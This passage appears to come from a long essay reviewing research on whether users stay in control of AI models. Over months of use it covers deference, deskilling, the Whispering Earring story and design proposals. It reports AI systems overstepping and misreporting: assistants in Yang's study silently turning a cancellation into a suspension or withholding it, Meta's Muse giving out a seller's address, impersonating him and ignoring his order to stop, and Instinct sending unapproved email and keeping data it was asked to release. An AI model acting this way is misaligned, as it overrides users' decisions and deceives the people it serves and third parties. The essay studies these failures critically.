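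Seeing a suggestion affects how people judge it, even when it is correct and complete. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, a judge who sees software's prediction that a defendant is likely to reoffend becomes more aware of the evidence that fits the prediction. It can help if people form their own view of a case before they see the software's, although they like systems that work this way less. An assistant that whispers suggestions during a conversation leaves the user no time to form a view first.

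Users may sense that they have no real choice when this is obvious. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on human oversight involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. An empty veto is harder to notice because the user does make a choice, and pressing "send" feels like being in charge.

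### A letter that changed the decision

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether people stop an assistant that alters the decision they asked it to carry out. In the experiment, 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the startup's lead investor withdrew $6,000. All the participants chose to pull out completely, signed a statement explaining why and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. Yang had scripted the assistant's responses.

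For 60 participants, the assistant wrote the letter they had asked for, and 53 of them sent it. Another 60 received a letter that suspended the investment instead of cancelling it. The full text was on the screen, but nothing marked the change. Participants could send the letter, request changes or hold it. In this second group, 45 sent the suspension letter, 7 got it corrected and sent a cancellation, and 8 sent nothing.

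Approval rates were almost the same in the two groups, with 88% of participants sending a letter when the assistant obeyed and 87% when it didn't. A provider that counted approvals would have seen no sign of a problem. Participants didn't report one either. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the assistant had questioned their decision, those with the altered letter averaged 2.57 and those whose assistant had obeyed averaged 2.52.

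Some of them may have noticed the change and liked it. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterward that they wanted suspension. Many people were wavering anyway, since 43% of those with the obedient assistant also ended up preferring suspension. The other 11 are the clearest failures, because they said they still wanted to cancel just after sending a letter that asked for suspension. Yang asked about this only after the letters had gone, so we can't tell what anyone understood when they sent them. People would probably read more carefully if their own money were at stake.

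Other participants had an assistant that openly questioned the decision, resisted it or asked whether they would like its opinion. In these groups, only 47% to 61% sent a letter, but every letter was a cancellation. The open objections stopped or delayed many people, which is a drawback, but people knew the assistant was objecting and the letters matched their decisions.

Yang also tested whether real language models alter decisions like this. In one test, a simulated founder spent ten turns discussing plans to list a company on the stock market, then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Yang ran this test 15 times with each of six models, all older than the newest ones available. Of the 90 responses, 9 carried out the decision, 36 included an email saying the listing was only paused or delayed, and 45 did not include the email.

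The earlier conversation seems to have caused much of this. In another test, a simulated executive talked with each model for ten rounds about having removed an employee, then asked for a message that went against the direction of the discussion. The models withheld the message in 73 of 270 runs. When Yang put the same requests to five of the models in a new conversation, they wrote all 130 messages.

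An assistant with a year of Ruth's mail has far more of her past statements to hold her to. If she decided after the meeting that she no longer wanted the raise, it might draft an email "postponing" her request instead of withdrawing it. She might well be skimming and miss that one word.

### Feeling in control

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* that people can feel less in control when an assistant asks for their approval every time.

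In one study, 450 Americans used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat, either a work meeting or a family discussion about a trip. Software played the other people. Participants first supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others to know. Some agents had access to all of this information, some only to the harmless parts and some to none of it.

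The researchers also varied when the agent asked for approval. In one version, the participant had to approve or edit every message. In another, the agent sent every message itself while the participant watched. In a third, the agent sent most messages itself but held back for approval any message in which a separate model detected something sensitive.

People whose agent asked for approval only on sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message. The estimated difference was 0.48 on the study's measure of perceived control (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also trusted the agent more and worried less about privacy. Yet they had less actual control, because people who review every message can stop any message from being sent.

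People felt more in control even though they had less formal control. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because constant requests tire people and shift responsibility onto them. An agent that asks at sensible moments may also seem more careful, so people feel safer with it.

It is less clear whether actual control also improved. Among participants whose agent could use everything, 68% of those with the selective agent noticed that it had revealed something sensitive, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who only watched. The researchers conclude that selective requests help people spot leaks. But each group had about 50 people, so the gap between 68% and 62% comes to three people and could easily be chance.

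The 62% figure is more informative. More than a third of the people who had to approve every message didn't recognise that any secret had come out, even though they could have blocked the messages containing their own secrets.

A selective agent also depends on its detector to catch sensitive messages. This one raised only 3 false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed about one in six of the messages that human annotators considered sensitive. A selective agent sends those without asking, so some of its users' greater sense of control may have been mistaken. People whose agent had missed something trusted it less, which suggests that at least some of them noticed.

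The study took about 15 minutes, and someone who has to approve 40 messages a day for months may check them much less carefully. Even the British writers who seldom edited the AI's version of their political opinions had only one short paragraph to think about.

### A whisper, a pen and a headset

Chen's earpiece, one of several attempts to help people during a task without taking it over, gives cues of at most three words. Participants rated how much it disrupted the conversation at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 4.73 for looking things up with a chatbot. They also thought it gave cues about as often as it should.

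Short cues interrupt less, but they leave no room for reasons. Ruth can't check "Last chance", whereas "Pay closes Friday, according to HR's March email" would let her judge the claim and perhaps remember the email. The lack of reasons hardly mattered in Chen's quiz, because participants could recognise a right answer when they heard it.

The earpiece could also wait until the wearer asks for help. To simulate this, Chen and colleagues removed the small model that decides when to speak and triggered the larger one at the right moments in their artificial dialogues. The cues scored 0.15 points higher on a five-point scale. Nobody pressed a button in this test, and real users would sometimes press it too late or not at all. But a user who asks for a cue knows one is coming and can be ready to judge it.

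In *The Pen*, Tussa and Heredia (2026) tried to give sessions with an assistant a clear beginning and end. Their device looks like a pen and sits behind the ear. The user puts it on to start a session, presses it to take a photograph, holds it down to ask a question and takes it off to finish. It vibrates to signal what it is doing.

Six people used the device for reading or for working at a whiteboard. They all understood that taking it off ended the session, and they found this a relief. They were less sure when the session began. One participant felt that it had started only after pressing the device, and people looked for a sound or vibration to confirm that the device was on. They felt more in control because they had to ask for help, but asking took effort, and some wanted more help without asking. Although none of them was negotiating with anyone, the finding about taking the device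 off supports Ruth's plan to cancel her instructions by taking out her earbud, since this is hard to do by accident and easy to understand.

*ChatMuse* intrudes much more than Chen's earpiece, which was mostly silent. It displays up to 50 words in a headset, including phrases the wearer could say, near the head of the person the wearer is looking at. The researchers tested it with six groups. Its AI agent had the option of showing nothing, but it offered support about 90% of the time.

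Wearers reacted very differently. One picked out keywords and felt free to ignore the rest. Another found it tiring to put the suggestions into her own words. In an earlier trial with simpler prototypes, one participant said, "Even though I know they're just suggestions, I feel pressure to respond". The researchers list this pressure among their system's risks because users may treat a suggestion as a directive. These users could ignore a suggestion but didn't feel free to, which is a problem of self-control in Sterz and colleagues' sense of the term.

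*ChatMuse* also learns from the wearer's eyes. It scores each suggestion by how long the wearer looked at it, divided by how long it should take to read:

u = t / T, where T = 60N / 238

- u is the usefulness score.
- t is the number of seconds the wearer spent looking at the suggestion.
- T is the expected reading time in seconds for a suggestion of N words.

The agent uses these scores when it writes its next suggestions. With this feedback on, wearers' words resembled the suggestions more closely in all six groups, and the increase was statistically significant in four. Speaking time was also more evenly shared, so the feedback may well have improved the conversations.

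But a suggestion gets a high score even when the wearer stares at it because it seems wrong, and a correct suggestion gets a low score if the wearer sees at a glance that it is right. For a 15-word suggestion, T is 3.8 seconds, so a wearer who spent 3.8 seconds doubting it would score it 1. Checking more carefully therefore makes wearers seem more approving. They also can't easily withhold this feedback, because they have to look at a suggestion to decide whether to reject it.

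### A keyboard in Toronto

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) relays what Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer, and a buyer named Usman told the *Guardian*. In late September 2026, Robb was using Meta's Muse to handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. When Usman asked whether it was still available, Muse immediately said it was, agreed a price and sent Robb's address. Several hours later, Usman arrived at the building with his wife and daughter and messaged to say he was there, and Muse answered, "yep I'm here!"

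Robb wasn't there and didn't know anyone was coming. The family left after about 20 minutes. An hour later Usman received an apology from Robb's account, also written by Muse, saying that Robb had "got tied up". Usman believed throughout that he was talking to Robb. He heard from the real Robb a day later.

It is unclear whether Muse broke its rules. Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, but says he never allowed Muse to give it to buyers or to accept low offers. He says a standing message setting let Muse act, and that he had expected it to ask again before anyone visited (EconoTimes, 2026, *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies*). *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Meta was investigating and that Muse might have been acting on permission it already had. Meta says Muse usually asks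 for permission (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

Both sides could be right. Muse's rule about checking before it sends an email also covers spending money, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. A Marketplace message is neither an email nor a purchase, but this one told a stranger where Robb lived. Permission to "reply to buyers" sounds minor, but it leaves the assistant to decide what the replies may contain. No sensible reading of that permission covers telling Usman that Robb was at home.

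Robb did not know any of this was happening, so he could not use his power to stop it. Afterward he knew exactly what was wrong. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Muse Said He Was Home* reports that he told Muse to stop sharing his address, then tested the instruction with friends, and Muse gave the address out again. If so, the instruction was a pseudo-option, meaning that it seemed to give him control but did not change what Muse did.

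Instinct, an invite-only assistant from the startup Spear Street Technology, caused a milder incident the month before. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, was testing it when it "sent an innocuous email on my behalf without checking with me first". The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) quotes her post. The email did no harm, but she disconnected her account. "One unauthorized action can reset that trust to zero," she wrote. Her reaction makes sense, because the next email might do harm and she couldn't read it before it was sent.

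Users can also lose control over what an assistant reads, and therefore over its user model. The journalist Jason Aten got a notification from Muse suggesting that a private conversation with his podcast co-host would make a good column. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Aten says he never let Muse read his messages and remembers choosing not to. He may have misremembered the setting, but even then he was wrong about what his assistant could see.

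An assistant may keep data it has already collected after a user withdraws its access. Claire Vo, another Instinct tester, disconnected the assistant from her Google account but received a summary of her inbox hours later. When she asked why, Instinct replied that it had stored her emails for later searches. Meta says people can tell Muse to "forget" specific things it has learned, but they first have to know what those things are.

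## Whether control survives long reliance

Katie Jacobs Stanton disconnected her assistant after one unauthorised email. She was only testing it, so she lost very little by stopping. Someone who has used an assistant for every difficult conversation in the past year can also disconnect it, but they may lose much more by doing so, and they may have become worse at noticing when they should.

### The Whispering Earring

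The blogger Scott Alexander's short story *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), usually called "The Whispering Earring", describes an extreme case of this worry. In it, a topaz earring whispers advice to whoever wears it. Its first advice is always "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

From then on the earring is always right. Its advice is always better than what the wearer would have thought of alone, though not the best possible. It aims only at the wearer's happiness, and will even tell someone to do a poor day's work and go home to bed if that would make them happiest.

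The earring begins by advising on major decisions and moves on to bedtimes and breakfasts. Eventually it speaks in hisses and clicks that stand for single muscle movements, and the wearer obeys them by reflex. Wearers usually end up rich and much loved, with large, happy families. But a visitor named Kadmi Rachumion learns from the priests who prepare the dead for burial that the wearers' neocortexes, the parts of the brain most involved in deliberate thought, have wasted away. He puts the earring on, questions it for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it in the deepest vault.

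The earring has no sponsor and never gives bad advice, so the usual complaints about assistants don't apply to it, but there is still an argument against it.

1. Whenever the wearer has a decision to make, the earring's advice is better for her than what she would have chosen alone.
2. So each time, she has good reason to follow it.
3. If she always follows it, she stops using her own judgment, and judgment that people don't use fades.
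4. To control an adviser, she has to be able to judge when to overrule it or get rid of it.
5. So a series of sensible decisions leaves her without control of the earring.

The argument shows that the wearer could do nothing about it if she were worse off, not that she is worse off. With a real assistant the first premise is often false, which makes the conclusion more worrying because there will be mistakes to catch. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* makes a similar case about AI, without the magic. A skill decays from disuse, the signals that would reveal an error fade, and nobody notices because each step is reasonable.

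### In defence of the earring

Some readers defend the earring. One commented under the original post, "Who the heck cares *who* is living such a life?" Scott Alexander asked in reply whether the commenter would swallow a parasitic worm that ate their brain, absorbed their goals and then lived much the same life, only better.

A more careful defence, which readers were debating in 2026, is that the wearer survives inside the earring. After her neocortex has withered, she apparently still has her memories, her ambitions and her love for her family, and the earring is the only place that information could be stored. Perhaps the earring is more like an artificial limb for the mind than a parasite. Another commenter on the 2012 post compared it to a device in Greg Egan's science fiction, a jewel in a person's head that learns to predict the brain's responses until surgeons can remove the brain.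 Philosophers who think, as Derek Parfit did, that survival is a matter of psychological continuity might say that Egan's characters survive the procedure.

But Egan's jewel learns to respond as its owner would, while the earring makes decisions that its wearer would not have made. If she would be happier as a colder or more conventional person, the earring has a reason to make her one. A commenter on the original post pointed out that he could win more chess games by asking a computer for each move, but that this would be boring, cheating or both. He would also hardly be playing. The defence also applies poorly to real products. Ruth's earbud assistant has her mail and some notes about her, so if her own judgment fades, the assistant has no copy of it.

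The other main defence is that wearers get outcomes they endorse. The records in the story cover 274 people and contain no case of anyone regretting the earring's advice. Defenders compare the earring to medication for attention deficit disorder, which helps people do what they have already decided to do, and to a wheelchair, which may weaken someone's legs while letting them go much further. Much ordinary help removes an obstacle between people and their goals without changing the goals, which is a good reason not to treat every kind of dependence as a harm.

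The records are weak evidence about the earring, though. Everyone who wore it for long had heard the warning and ignored it. People who cared most about making their own decisions would probably have taken it off at once and received no later advice to regret, so the satisfied wearers are a selected group. The records also contain no case of anyone disobeying the earring without regretting it, yet every long-term wearer had disobeyed it by keeping it on. Either all of them regretted keeping it on, or the records leave out the warning, which is the advice that matters most here.

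The people who approved were also losing the ability to disapprove. Bob had the same problem, because once the recommender system had converted him to conspiracy theories, he was glad that it had.

Defenders answer that a malicious earring wouldn't have warned anybody, and that the warning makes wearing it a matter of informed consent. The warning does count against malice, but it is a single sentence without reasons, and the earring doesn't repeat it when the wearer has seen more of what is happening to her. Before deciding, one commenter wanted to know whether a person's own decision-making grows faster with the earring or stops growing. Researchers can study that question for real assistants.

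### Reliance, deference and lost skills

Four things can happen to someone who uses an assistant for a long time, and people often treat them as one.

| | What it means | How it might look in Ruth after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | She uses the assistant regularly, and doing without it would be costly | She won't schedule a meeting with Colin on a day when the earbud is charging |
| Deference | She accepts suggestions without judging them | She repeats the cue before she has thought about it |
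| Loss of skill | She does worse alone than she used to | She can no longer think of an opening sentence |
| Loss of control | She can't understand, change or stop the assistant's influence in time | She can't tell that "Mention Dana" exploits Colin's guilt, or she can tell but doesn't feel able to refuse |

Any of these can occur without the others. A business owner may rely on an accountant for twenty years and still question every figure. A new user can defer completely on the first day, before any skill has faded. Long reliance mainly threatens two of the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, knowledge and self-control, while the off switch may still work perfectly.

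*Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* argues that losing a skill reduces control over an assistant only if the user needs that skill to judge what the assistant is doing. This is its answer to the objection that people already delegate to maps, calculators, doctors and friends, and don't miss being able to read a paper map. Drivers who can't read a map can still tell whether they have reached the right house. Ruth could forget how to phrase a formal email and still be able to tell whether a draft is true, whether it is kind and whether she wants Colin to read it.

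She needs to keep track of what happened to Dana, what Colin finds hurtful and how much trouble an extra $3,000 is worth to her. Otherwise, she knows only that the phrases "Leeds contract" and "Mention Dana" tend to work.

People who stop composing replies can find it hard to stay good at judging them, because people often learn to judge replies by composing their own. If Ruth never negotiates alone, she sees only how Colin reacts to lines the assistant chose. She also gets poorer feedback than the driver does. If the assistant loses her $1,000 or some of Colin's goodwill, she won't know, because she never finds out what he would have said to her own words.

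### Accepting wrong answers

Deference can appear within a single session. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents as the ball's price, but the answer is five cents.

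In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as much as they liked. The people with the chatbot didn't know that the researchers had instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation either way. They consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

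| | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which they distinguish from deliberately handing a single task to a tool, as people do with a calculator. The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that tempt people anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence of harm. That comparison includes puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

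People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77.0% versus 65.3%), and getting more wrong answers from it didn't significantly reduce their confidence. Those who trusted AI more followed its wrong answers more often. Trust seems likely to grow over months of mostly good suggestions, so a long-term user may be less prepared than a beginner for a bad one.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. When they asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% for people with no time limit. Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles but didn't make them noticeably more likely to follow a wrong answer. Giving users more time with a suggestion may therefore achieve little if they don't use it to check the suggestion.

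Motivation and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still accepted more than half of the wrong advice, even though the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes. Ruth has a strong motive to get her replies right, but no one tells her after each meeting which cues were bad.

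### When the help stops

To find out whether people have lost a skill, researchers have to take the assistant away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, did this in three randomised experiments. Some participants solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give them the answer if they asked. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they had three more problems to solve alone. A control group worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on correct answers.

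| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the difference. The researchers dropped people who couldn't solve the early problems, but in the AI group the chatbot could solve those problems for them, so weaker participants stayed in. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

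How people used the help seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they mostly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems on their own. The 27% who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as the control group. All of them had scored about the same on the earlier test, but they chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

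Part of the effect is surely lost practice, because the control group had just worked through up to a dozen more problems by themselves. Lost practice doesn't explain as well why people skipped problems. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels harder. They also think that people who don't struggle with a problem never find out what they can do. Either could affect Ruth, who might come to find three seconds of silence from Colin unbearable without a voice in her ear. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterward, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day.

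Experienced professionals may be affected too. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors in Poland who use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 of these examinations. In late 2021 their four clinics introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, which was on or off depending on the date.

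The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The average number of adenomas found per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.071), and the number of advanced adenomas didn't change.

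This was a before-and-after comparison, with no group of doctors who never got the software. The later patients were slightly younger and so less likely to have adenomas. The researchers still found lower detection after adjusting for age and sex. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, warns that other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the researchers didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect, and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

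### Workers who kept what they had learned

By contrast, the study closest to Ruth's situation found benefits from using an AI assistant. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer-support workers, some of whom got an assistant that read their chats with customers and suggested replies they could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained most.

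Sometimes the software failed for a few minutes or hours. In September 2020, an engineer's test crashed it, and the share of chats without any suggestion rose from the usual 30–40% to nearly 100%. These outages let the researchers observe how workers performed without the assistant. If it had only been doing the work for them, they should have slowed to the speed they had before using it, or below.

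During outages, workers' chats were still an estimated 15 to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. Workers who hit an outage after one month with the assistant were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who hit one after three months clearly were. Workers who had followed the suggestions closely from the beginning improved the most, and those who had mostly ignored them didn't improve at all. Workers seem to have learned by trying suggested replies and seeing how customers reacted.

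Outages were rare and didn't happen at random, so the estimates are rough. They also measure only speed, because the researchers had no record of whether each chat solved the customer's problem. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if following suggestions simply erodes skill.

Both groups regularly worked without help, so that can't fully explain why the workers learned while the doctors got worse. Three other differences might help explain it. The doctors were already experts and had less to learn. They also got little feedback, since nobody tells a doctor about an adenoma they missed, whereas an annoyed customer usually shows it. And the software gave the doctors a spot to look at, while it gave the workers a sentence they could reuse with the next customer. Ruth's assistant falls in between. She can see how Colin reacts and reuse a good argument, but a cue like "Last chance" only teaches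 her to be frightened.

The same workers gained skill but also deferred more to the assistant. They followed 38% of its suggestions on average, and the share rose over the months, especially among those who had been most sceptical. It rose just as quickly among the most skilled workers, although the assistant slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these workers may be relying on it too much, accepting adequate suggestions to save the effort of writing better replies themselves.

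The outage study shows that workers could do the job without the assistant, but it didn't test whether they would notice if the assistant started giving subtly bad advice. Shaw and Nave tested that, but with people who had used their chatbot for only a few minutes. A better test of long-term control would give wrong suggestions both to people who had used an assistant for a year and to beginners, and compare the results.

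### The cost of leaving

A user who notices a problem still has to be willing to act on it. Suppose we use invented scores from 0 to 100 to rate how well Ruth's working life goes with and without the assistant. The difference between the two scores is how much she would lose by giving it up.

| | With the assistant | If she stopped now | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 50 | 10 |
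| December, if the assistant has improved | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| December, if Ruth manages less well alone | 60 | 35 | 25 |

In January, the provider could make the assistant up to 10 points worse, perhaps by favouring sponsors or pushing Ruth harder, before she would do better without it. By December, the provider could make it up to 25 points worse. Ruth has the same right to switch it off, but threatening to do so now protects her much less.

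Ruth would lose the same amount by leaving in both December cases, but only one gives her reason to complain. If the assistant has improved, she would put up with a score as low as 50, which she would have had without it. If she has become worse at managing alone, she would put up with anything above 35, and could end up worse off than if she had never started. The important question is therefore whether the user could still get back to where she began. A large loss from leaving is not a bad sign in itself, since giving up anything really useful involves a large loss.

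Ruth can find it harder to manage without the assistant even if her skills don't decline. She may have stopped keeping her own notes because the assistant remembers everything, and Colin may now expect long, polished emails within minutes. People also give up alternatives to the assistant. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues describe a visually impaired person who doesn't sign up for a programme that would help them get around the city, because their assistant already does this. They call this material dependence and distinguish it from emotional dependence, where parting with the assistant is painful or even impossible. Donath's "social nakedness" would be a mild form of emotional dependence.

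The provider can also end the relationship. In early 2023 the company Luka discontinued some features of Replika, its AI companion, and users said they felt they had lost their best friend. Manzini and colleagues argue that a provider whose users have come to depend on it for essential needs takes on duties toward them, including taking steps to limit the harm if the service has to end. Without such duties, the provider can withdraw and leave the user to bear most of the harm.

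People who know they rely too much on an AI assistant may still not cut back. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes chess students who could ask an AI for help whenever they wanted. They knew they relied on it too much, yet they used it more and more. Each request for help has almost no immediate downside, while the benefit of doing without it comes much later. The same is true for a user who means to go back to writing their own messages but keeps putting it off.

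### How a user could check

Ruth can't tell whether she is still in control by asking herself, since the people in Shaw and Nave's experiment felt more confident when they had a chatbot, even though it was often wrong. She also can't tell from how often she rejects suggestions, because if she rejects almost none, the assistant may be very good or she may have stopped checking.

A friend could write ten drafts in the assistant's style and put a problem in five of them, such as a false deadline, a claim Ruth can't support or a remark that would hurt Colin. Ruth would then say which ones she would send. Someone who usually misses half of such problems has only about a 3% chance of catching all five, so even a short test is informative. She should take it when she is busy, because that is how she normally reads drafts. The test can't reproduce the pressure of a cue in her ear, so a good result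 would be better evidence about her emails than about her meetings.

To find out what she would lose by giving up the assistant, a user has to go without it for a while. She could toss a coin each morning for a month to decide whether to use it that day, because if she picked the days herself, she would probably use it on the hard ones. She should compare the days without it both with the days when she uses it and with how she managed before she had it. She should give less weight to the first few days without it, since Liu's participants did worse immediately after losing their help. She may find that some conversations go better than she feared.

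She can also write her own reply before she looks at a suggestion. If she then switches to the assistant's version every time, she should be able to say what is better about it. "It's usually right" is a poor reason to bring up Dana, though it would be good enough for choosing a route to the airport.

One commenter on Scott Alexander's post said he would wear the earring for a day or two each week, and would take it off for a month if it ever told him to do something for which he could see no plausible reason. This plan would keep him in practice at making his own decisions, and he would decide when to stop before he had grown used to the advice. But he would have to judge what is plausible, and a persuasive assistant can supply a plausible reason for nearly anything. The month off would at least give him time to reconsider without the earring's advice.

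What Ruth should do depends on which test she fails. If she catches the friend's errors but dreads a day without the earbud, her judgment is fine, and she should make it easier to stop using the assistant by keeping her own notes and having some easy conversations with Colin unaided. If she gets through the unaided days comfortably but misses the errors, she could stop using the assistant but wouldn't know when she should. She should then stop using it for anything she can't check, beginning with what she says to Colin about other people.

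## Designs and rules meant to keep the user in charge

Few people will ask a friend to plant errors in their drafts, or will toss a coin every morning to decide whether to use their assistant. Several writers have instead proposed assistants that would keep their users thinking. Developers and legislators have also written rules against some kinds of influence. Hardly anyone has tested the proposed designs on users, so most of the evidence about them is indirect.

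### Reasoning with the user

The Anchoring Problem is the difficulty of telling a real change in someone's values from an excuse. Lang's answer is what he calls co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user deliberate together and give each other reasons. The adviser can compare the user's behaviour over long periods, while the user knows how they feel and what is going on around them.

Lang expects people to hold the same values they held last week unless something has changed. Users who say something has changed must explain the change but needn't defend the new value. A sudden, large change needs a better explanation than a small one. The adviser can't veto anything and can only decline to update its picture of the user until it hears a good explanation. If the discussion settles nothing, the adviser waits for more information.

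In one of Lang's examples, a utilitarian decides that giving away his spare money is too demanding. The adviser might ask whether his beliefs have seemed too demanding before, whether he acted on them anyway, and what is different this time. If he feels that he is betraying himself, he probably still holds the old belief and is failing to live up to it. If the belief now feels foreign, he has probably changed. Lang treats such feelings only as clues because they can mislead, as when Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim.

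Co-reasoning gives users a real say in what their assistant should aim for, but it favours whoever argues better. The user carries much of the burden of proof against an adviser that may have read years of their mail. When the Boston consultants challenged their AI model, it argued harder. Lang leaves open how the design could work for people with little self-insight or limited capacity for long discussion. He also requires the adviser's explanations to match how it reached its doubts, which language models can't yet guarantee. An adviser that invented a plausible reason would break this rule without the user noticing.

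### Asking instead of steering

An assistant could also stick mostly to asking questions. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people who refuse AI help may become ineffective, while those who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life". He wants assistants to work like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but doesn't try to persuade them of the tutor's own answers.

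Koralus bases this on an idea he calls erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek word for a question. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering an appropriate range of questions. Suppose you think that a justified, true belief is always knowledge. Somebody then asks about a person who looks at a watch at noon and reads "noon", not realising that the watch is broken. The person's belief is true and justified, but most people say it isn't knowledge, so they revise their view. According to Koralus, the new view is their own, no matter who asked the question, because the question helped them reach a judgment they can stand by.

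Because nobody can consider every question, Koralus would have the assistant draw on sets of questions that communities of inquirers have found worth asking, and let users choose which communities to join. He also wants users to own the system's important settings and have enough privacy to think freely while using it.

An assistant can also manipulate a user by asking questions. Koralus imagines a food-delivery app that asks a hurried customer, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" The customer orders the popular dish for fear of missing out, a reason he would reject if he thought about it. By the same reasoning, rephrasing "Last chance" as a question wouldn't make it acceptable. Koralus says the assistant must be trying to help the user reach a stable judgment, which he thinks it can do only if it seeks the truth itself.

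An assistant's questions can get users thinking, but they aren't neutral, and users can't easily tell how the questions influence them. Koralus admits that a tutor's own views guide which questions come up, and in the *Reactive Writers* study, an assistant influenced writers largely through the topics it raised. Still, Yang cites earlier research in which prompting users to examine AI advice reduced their overreliance on it. Many of the goals that people set with Leon, the career coach, had nothing to do with their careers.

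### Stepping back, and stepping in

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, contains draft text that developers could add to the rules they give their models. In this text, the assistant advises the user, who makes the decision. When a decision is unusually important, the assistant asks whether the user should be making it so quickly, alone or with so little information. When the user presents two options, it looks for others. It gives a recommendation if the user wants one and it knows enough to do so.

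The draft also has a rule about steering. In one scenario, a US senator's aide asks which health bills to prioritise, based on which can pass and which will please voters. Ideally, the assistant ranks the bills by those criteria, then mentions separately that a pandemic preparedness bill does badly on both but could matter enormously. An assistant that cared about pandemics could instead rank that bill higher and make up a political reason. Keeping the point separate lets the aide easily set it aside.

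The researcher wrote ideal replies for four scenarios and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models often gave detailed analysis when they should have questioned how the person was making the decision. The work took a couple of days and shows only that the models fell short of one person's ideal. Nobody measured whether users make better decisions with the ideal replies.

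The draft suggests that an assistant should challenge how a user sees a decision if the user would be grateful "either now or in hindsight". This test is reasonable for advice to sleep on a decision, but risky for anything that changes what a user values. Bob, for example, was grateful in hindsight for the conspiracy theories.

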